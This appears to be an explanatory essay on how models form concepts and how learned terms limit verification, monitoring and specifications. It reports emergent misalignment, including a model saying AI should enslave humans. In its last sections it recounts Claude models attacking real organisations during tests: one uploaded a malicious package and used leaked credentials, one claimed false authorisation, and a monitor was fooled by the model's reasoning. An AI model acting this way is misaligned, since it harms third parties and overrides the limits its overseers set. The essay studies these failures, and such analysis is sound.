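Training can reveal how a model groups behaviour, because a change to one behaviour may spread to others that the model treats as similar. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers named this effect *emergent misalignment*.

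In another version of the data, the users explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but the model trained on this version gave almost no hostile answers. The model therefore seems to have grouped the examples by what they implied about the assistant's intentions, not by the flaws in the code. People might well group them the same way, but an engineer who thinks of the training data as "insecure code" would expect only the model's code to change.

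Later studies looked for the category inside the models. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues extracted a direction from one misaligned model. Removing it from other models trained on different harmful data sharply reduced their misalignment too. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of such models before and after the extra training and concluded that the training reuses functions the neurons already had.

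These findings suggest that the broad category existed before anyone trained the model on insecure code, but they don't explain why training draws on it. One explanation is that the model learns to play a malicious character, because in the text it first learned from, people who secretly sabotage others' code tend to do other bad things too. Another is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Soligo and Turner could train a model to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally, but only by penalising changes on other topics, and the narrow solution was less efficient and less stable. Both explanations may be right, since a "character" inside a network could consist of such a general direction.

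A third possibility, which fits the evidence less well, is that the extra training only weakens the model's safety training. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It accepted far more of these requests than the insecure-code model but gave fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions.

### Chess concepts that people did not have

In some fields, a model may have useful concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, so no human labels or games shaped its categories. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its representation for concepts that the best human players could learn.

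To find candidate concepts, the researchers compared the positions that follow from AlphaZero's chosen moves with those that follow from moves it considered and rejected, and looked for directions in the network's activations that separate the two. They kept a candidate only if it passed two tests. First, a weaker version of the network had to choose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions after training on examples of the concept. Second, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

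Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. Some of the improvement may come from practice, and four players are too few to measure the improvement precisely. But the result suggests that people can learn at least some concepts from a model even when no word for them exists.

The study provides little evidence about concepts that cannot be taught, because the first test removed them. In chess, unlike in most fields, if AlphaZero's idea of a good position differs from a grandmaster's, they can play the game out and see who wins. No comparable result would show whose idea was better if a chatbot and its designers had different ideas of harm.

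### Whose concept is the standard

People often do not share one concept of "safe" or "harmful", so there is often no single human concept to compare a model's category with. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three reasons why the people who label training data disagree. Some misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's question instead of the model's answer. Sometimes the instructions are ambiguous, as when a ban on offensive language leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it. And some annotators have different values.

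Each reason for disagreement among annotators calls for a different response: better training, clearer instructions, or a discussion about whose values should count. Companies often take a majority vote instead, which hides why the annotators disagreed. A vote can also produce a concept that none of them holds. If Ann objects to texts about weapons or drugs, Ben to weapons or slurs, and Cleo to drugs or slurs, the majority vote rejects texts about any of the three, though each annotator objects to only two.

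| The text mentions only | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Drugs | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Slurs | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A model that learns perfectly from the majority labels will object to all three subjects, although each annotator accepts one of them.

Oesterling and colleagues built a small concept bottleneck model for each annotator to find out what that person or language model meant by "unsafe". Each bottleneck model checks a text for 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and learns from the annotator's past labels which ones count against the text. A concept can only make a text less safe, which prevents odd rules such as "texts about food are safe". The method predicted the labels of language-model annotators with over 80% accuracy. Among human annotators, it showed that demographic groups differed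 systematically in what they considered unsafe.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguity and values is not sharp. For example, a company that decides teachers may quote slurs is both clarifying its policy and making a value judgment.

Their method also uses terms from models to describe people's concepts. GPT-4o proposed the 483 concepts, and a second model decides which texts contain them. If an annotator objects to sarcasm and the list doesn't include it, her labels will look inconsistent even if she applies her own rule perfectly.

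## Writing and checking requirements whose terms are learned

After people agree on what "pedestrian" or "unsafe" should mean, someone still has to put the word into a requirement that a computer can check. People usually use a trained network to define the word, which limits what any check can establish.

### Proofs about whatever the detector calls a pedestrian

*Formal verification* means proving that a network obeys a rule on every input the proof covers, including inputs that nobody has tested. Engineers combine the network and the rule into one logical formula, and a program called a solver searches for an input that breaks the rule. If no such input exists, the rule holds, and if one does, the solver can usually produce an example.

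This works for rules about the numbers that enter and leave the network, such as "a tiny change to the image must not change the answer". It doesn't work directly for "brake for pedestrians", because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make this point about stop signs: anyone who could write such a definition would not need machine learning to detect them. They propose using a second network, g, to define the word. If f is the network that drives the car, the rule for pedestrians becomes

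if g(image) = "pedestrian", then f(image) = "brake"

A proof of this rule shows that f brakes for every image that g classifies as a pedestrian. If g misses a man behind an umbrella and f does not brake, the car still satisfies the rule.

Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't make the same systematic errors. The solver can find the conflict if g recognises people with umbrellas and f misses them, but the proof succeeds if both miss them. Different training makes shared errors less likely, but the proof still covers only what g detects.

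"Every input" also includes images that look like static, and g may classify some of them as pedestrians. Engineers learn little from such a counterexample. They can add another network that recognises realistic images and restrict the rule to those, but then the proof depends on two learned categories.

Training a detector for each word takes work, so Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, took the meanings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP represents images and text in the same format. The researchers averaged its representations of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" to get a direction for "metallic". They then fitted a simple map from an image classifier's representation to CLIP's, and checked rules such as

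if the classifier answers "truck", then "wheels" scores higher than "ears"

The map starts from the classifier's representation, so the solver has to handle only the classifier's last layer. Each check took at most a few seconds.

Mangal and colleagues say that such a proof is sound only relative to the meanings that the map gives to the words. They tested those meanings on labelled photographs. For trucks, the expected concepts usually outscored irrelevant ones, except in comparisons involving the concept "text". The map also passes on the classifier's mistakes. In one photograph, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane from the photograph itself, but labelled the classifier's translated representation "ship". The words in the rule therefore describe the photograph as the classifier represents it, and Xie and colleagues wanted to avoid this dependence on the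 classifier.

The proofs also apply only within a limited region. The researchers recorded the range of each number in the representation across photographs of a class and checked the rule inside those ranges, so a proof might not cover a truck in an unusual setting. Even within the ranges, a proof shows that the classifier represents wheels more strongly than ears, but not that it relies on them. A follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), replaces proof with statistical analysis and uses similar comparisons to locate faults and monitor a network in operation.

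### An error budget

Suppose engineers have proved that a car brakes whenever its detector reports a pedestrian. Pedestrians appear in 2% of the camera's frames, and the detector misses 0.5% of them. The share of frames with a missed pedestrian is

0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. In any of these frames the car can fail to brake for a pedestrian without contradicting the proof. If the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in a new city, the share is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

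| Quantity | Home city | New city | How engineers can establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported pedestrians for whom the car does not brake | 0 | 0 | Proof |
| Frames with a pedestrian | 2% | 2% | Counting in each city |
| Pedestrians missed | 0.5% | 10% | Testing in each city |
| Frames in which the car can break the rule | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | Multiplying the two rows above |

The proof covers only the first row and is equally valid in both cities. Remedies for reasoning shortcuts, such as concept labels, may reduce the number of missed pedestrians, but engineers would still have to measure that number.

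Measuring a pedestrian detector's miss rate takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than 0.5% of pedestrians, engineers need about 600 independent frames with pedestrians and no misses, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If 2% of frames contain pedestrians, engineers must collect about 30,000 frames, and many more if the same person appears in several of them. The people who label the frames must also decide whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

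The last row is an upper limit, because the car may brake for some other reason. It also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. A detector that occasionally loses each pedestrian for a single frame is much safer than one that never detects a few pedestrians at all, but both can have a miss rate of 0.5%.

### Rules about measurable quantities

Engineers can avoid the word "pedestrian" by requiring the car to stay at least two metres from any object. In Tempe, such a rule would have applied to the woman with the bicycle however the software classified her, because the radar had detected something there.

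The distance may still come from a trained network. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that estimate distances and clearances from camera images and check rules such as "the clearance has stayed above two metres for the last K steps". A method called *conformal prediction* turns the estimates into lower bounds. Suppose engineers make 99 test drives and record the monitor's largest overestimate of the clearance on each. If the 90th smallest of these errors is 0.6 metres, there is at least a 90% chance that the monitor will never overestimate by more than 0.6 metres on another drive of the same kind. An estimate of 2.5 metres then gives a lower bound of only 1.9 metres, so the monitor can't certify that the car is obeying the two-metre rule.

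The guarantee assumes that the new drive is *exchangeable* with the test drives, roughly as if someone had drawn them all from the same shuffled pile. A drive in a new city may not meet this assumption. A distance is easier to check than a pedestrian detector's output, because people can measure it with a laser without first agreeing on a definition.

One drawback is that these checks can be too cautious. When Hoxha and colleagues estimated the clearance at each step and combined the results, the bounds became very conservative over long periods. Directly estimating the minimum clearance over the whole period gave bounds up to four times tighter, but the minimum was harder to learn. Both kinds of bound held at the stated rate on real driving data from Waymo.

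A rule about objects also treats a plastic bag like a child, so the car may brake hard for rubbish. Restricting the rule to pedestrians would bring the learned category back. Some requirements have no measurable substitute. A chatbot can easily obey a list of banned words, but the list would block a question about killing a Python process and allow a carefully worded request for help with an attack.

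### Wider boundaries and questions

Another option is to keep the word "pedestrian" but apply it broadly, so that the car brakes for anything that might be one. Suppose 2% of frames contain a pedestrian, and a lower cut-off reduces the share of these that the detector misses from 0.5% to 0.1%. Frames with a missed pedestrian then fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. But if the detector now also reports a pedestrian in 2% of the frames that contain none, these false reports make up 0.98 × 0.02, or 1.96%, of all frames. That is about as many as the correct reports, so about half of the reports that make the car brake would be wrong.

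Lowering the cut-off helps only with cases that score between the new cut-off and the old one. If the detector gives someone in a wheelchair a score of 0.01, it will still miss them after the cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.2.

A system could instead refer borderline cases to a person. A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres in a second, which leaves almost no time for this, but a chatbot's operator could do it. If the chatbot receives a million requests a day, 1% are borderline, and each takes a minute to review, the operator would need about 21 people working eight hours a day. The method fails when the system is confidently wrong, because it then doesn't refer the case. For example, the diamond-making agent wouldn't refer the question of whether carbon-14 counts if it had already settled on an answer.

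### New words for a model's categories

The wording of a requirement could also show that a model's category differs from the human one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin new words for human concepts they want to teach models and for model concepts they need to learn. Calling a model's own version of sentiment "sentiment-M" would remind researchers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

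Researchers create a word by adding an entry to a language model's vocabulary, which the model represents as a list of numbers. They train the model on prompts that contain the word, along with better and worse responses. Training adjusts the new entry's numbers and keeps all other weights fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

In one experiment, researchers taught the model Gemma a word for varied answers. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it strongly favoured 5 and 7, and even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. The new word raised this chance considerably. In another experiment, the word's meaning came from Gemma's own judgments. Gemma rated its responses, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely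 "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. It refused to write one that was extremely "not good", as if the recipe were dangerous. Refusals were often among its lowest-rated responses.

A longer description in ordinary language might work just as well as a new word, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts and asked the model to explain each one. They then tested whether replacing the word in the prompt with the model's explanation had the same effect. In the table, 0% is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

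| Concept | New word | Model's description of it | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

An explanation can pass this test and still mislead people. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for an early version of the one-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened responses from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. English speakers don't use "lack" to mean "brief", so a requirement that used the word could work on both models even though a person reading it would misunderstand it.

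Each new word needs its own examples and training, and may work no better than a plain instruction. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word for answers suited to children and another for short answers. On the same kind of scale, the word for children's answers scored 69%, compared with 86% for an ordinary instruction. When they used both words together, the score fell to 23%. Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations, especially after training on more varied prompts, so the training may be part of the problem.

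A handful of examples also leaves it unclear exactly which cases a new word covers, as it does with existing words. Nearly all these experiments taught human concepts to models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes concepts that matter to a model but fit no human category as underexplored.

### Attacks on systems that a model called simulated

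The word "simulated" was important in some tests of AI agents. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident and a detailed analysis in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems it was allowed to attack. The tests therefore relied on an unwritten rule, roughly "attack only what belongs to the simulation", and the prompts misinformed the model about where the simulation ended.

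Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most programmers get Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment simulated. It once wrote that a bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but at the next step it decided that the internet was probably simulated.

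To find out whether the model could tell real systems from simulated ones, Anthropic showed the results of its actions to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of real systems, while the model had clearly done so for 1% during the session. Its use of "simulated" depended heavily on what it had already been doing, so a test on isolated examples would have greatly overestimated how well it would apply the word.

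Even a better judgment did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

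Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. When researchers interrupted it with questions, it usually said that the company was real and that it was authorised to enter the company's system. It took some action against the company in 69% of replays, and in 67% when given further evidence that the company was real. The share fell to 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit ban from the operator. A rule about "simulated" systems would have used the wrong word for this model, because its behaviour depended on whether access was "authorised".

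One of Anthropic's monitors had a weakness like that of a proof whose terms come from the network under test. When the monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

These results describe what the models wrote and did, and reveal little about their internal concepts. Mythos 5's concept of "simulated" may have expanded to suit its task, or it may have had the ordinary human concept and ignored it. Anthropic calls the problem biased reasoning and recklessness, not a difference in concepts. In July, it had said the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation because it relied on the models' own statements.

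Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos 5's internal states with a tool that describes them in plain language. At 19% of the steps where the model called the environment simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

Many of the models' training environments were simulations, so the conclusion "this is simulated" was usually correct there. Anthropic suggests that this may bias models towards that conclusion when they are uncertain, though it found no definite cause. Such a bias would resemble a category that matches the human one only on familiar data.

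### Other rules for the same tests

The methods for rewriting a rule for a car also apply to these agents. A list of permitted addresses would replace "simulated" with something a computer can check. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were allowed, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. If three more steps followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%. A network that blocks every address not on the list does not depend on the model's judgment. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

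A wider boundary would also have worked, but it would have made the tests impossible to run. Anthropic's standard filters against hacking, which it switches off for such tests, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. But the test instructions themselves also triggered the filters, as did many steps that the models took before reaching the internet.

Asking would have helped only if the model had noticed something to ask about. Opus 4.7 questioned its authorisation in 1.5% of replays, but when researchers asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that no one had. Questions also annoy users. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that had learned to avoid unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found that version much more usable, but it did slightly worse on alignment tests. It had also skipped some training exercises in accepting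 that a task is impossible, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalising questions.

If a model asks a question, someone also has to receive it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the test software made the command fail. During the session, it tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's computer.
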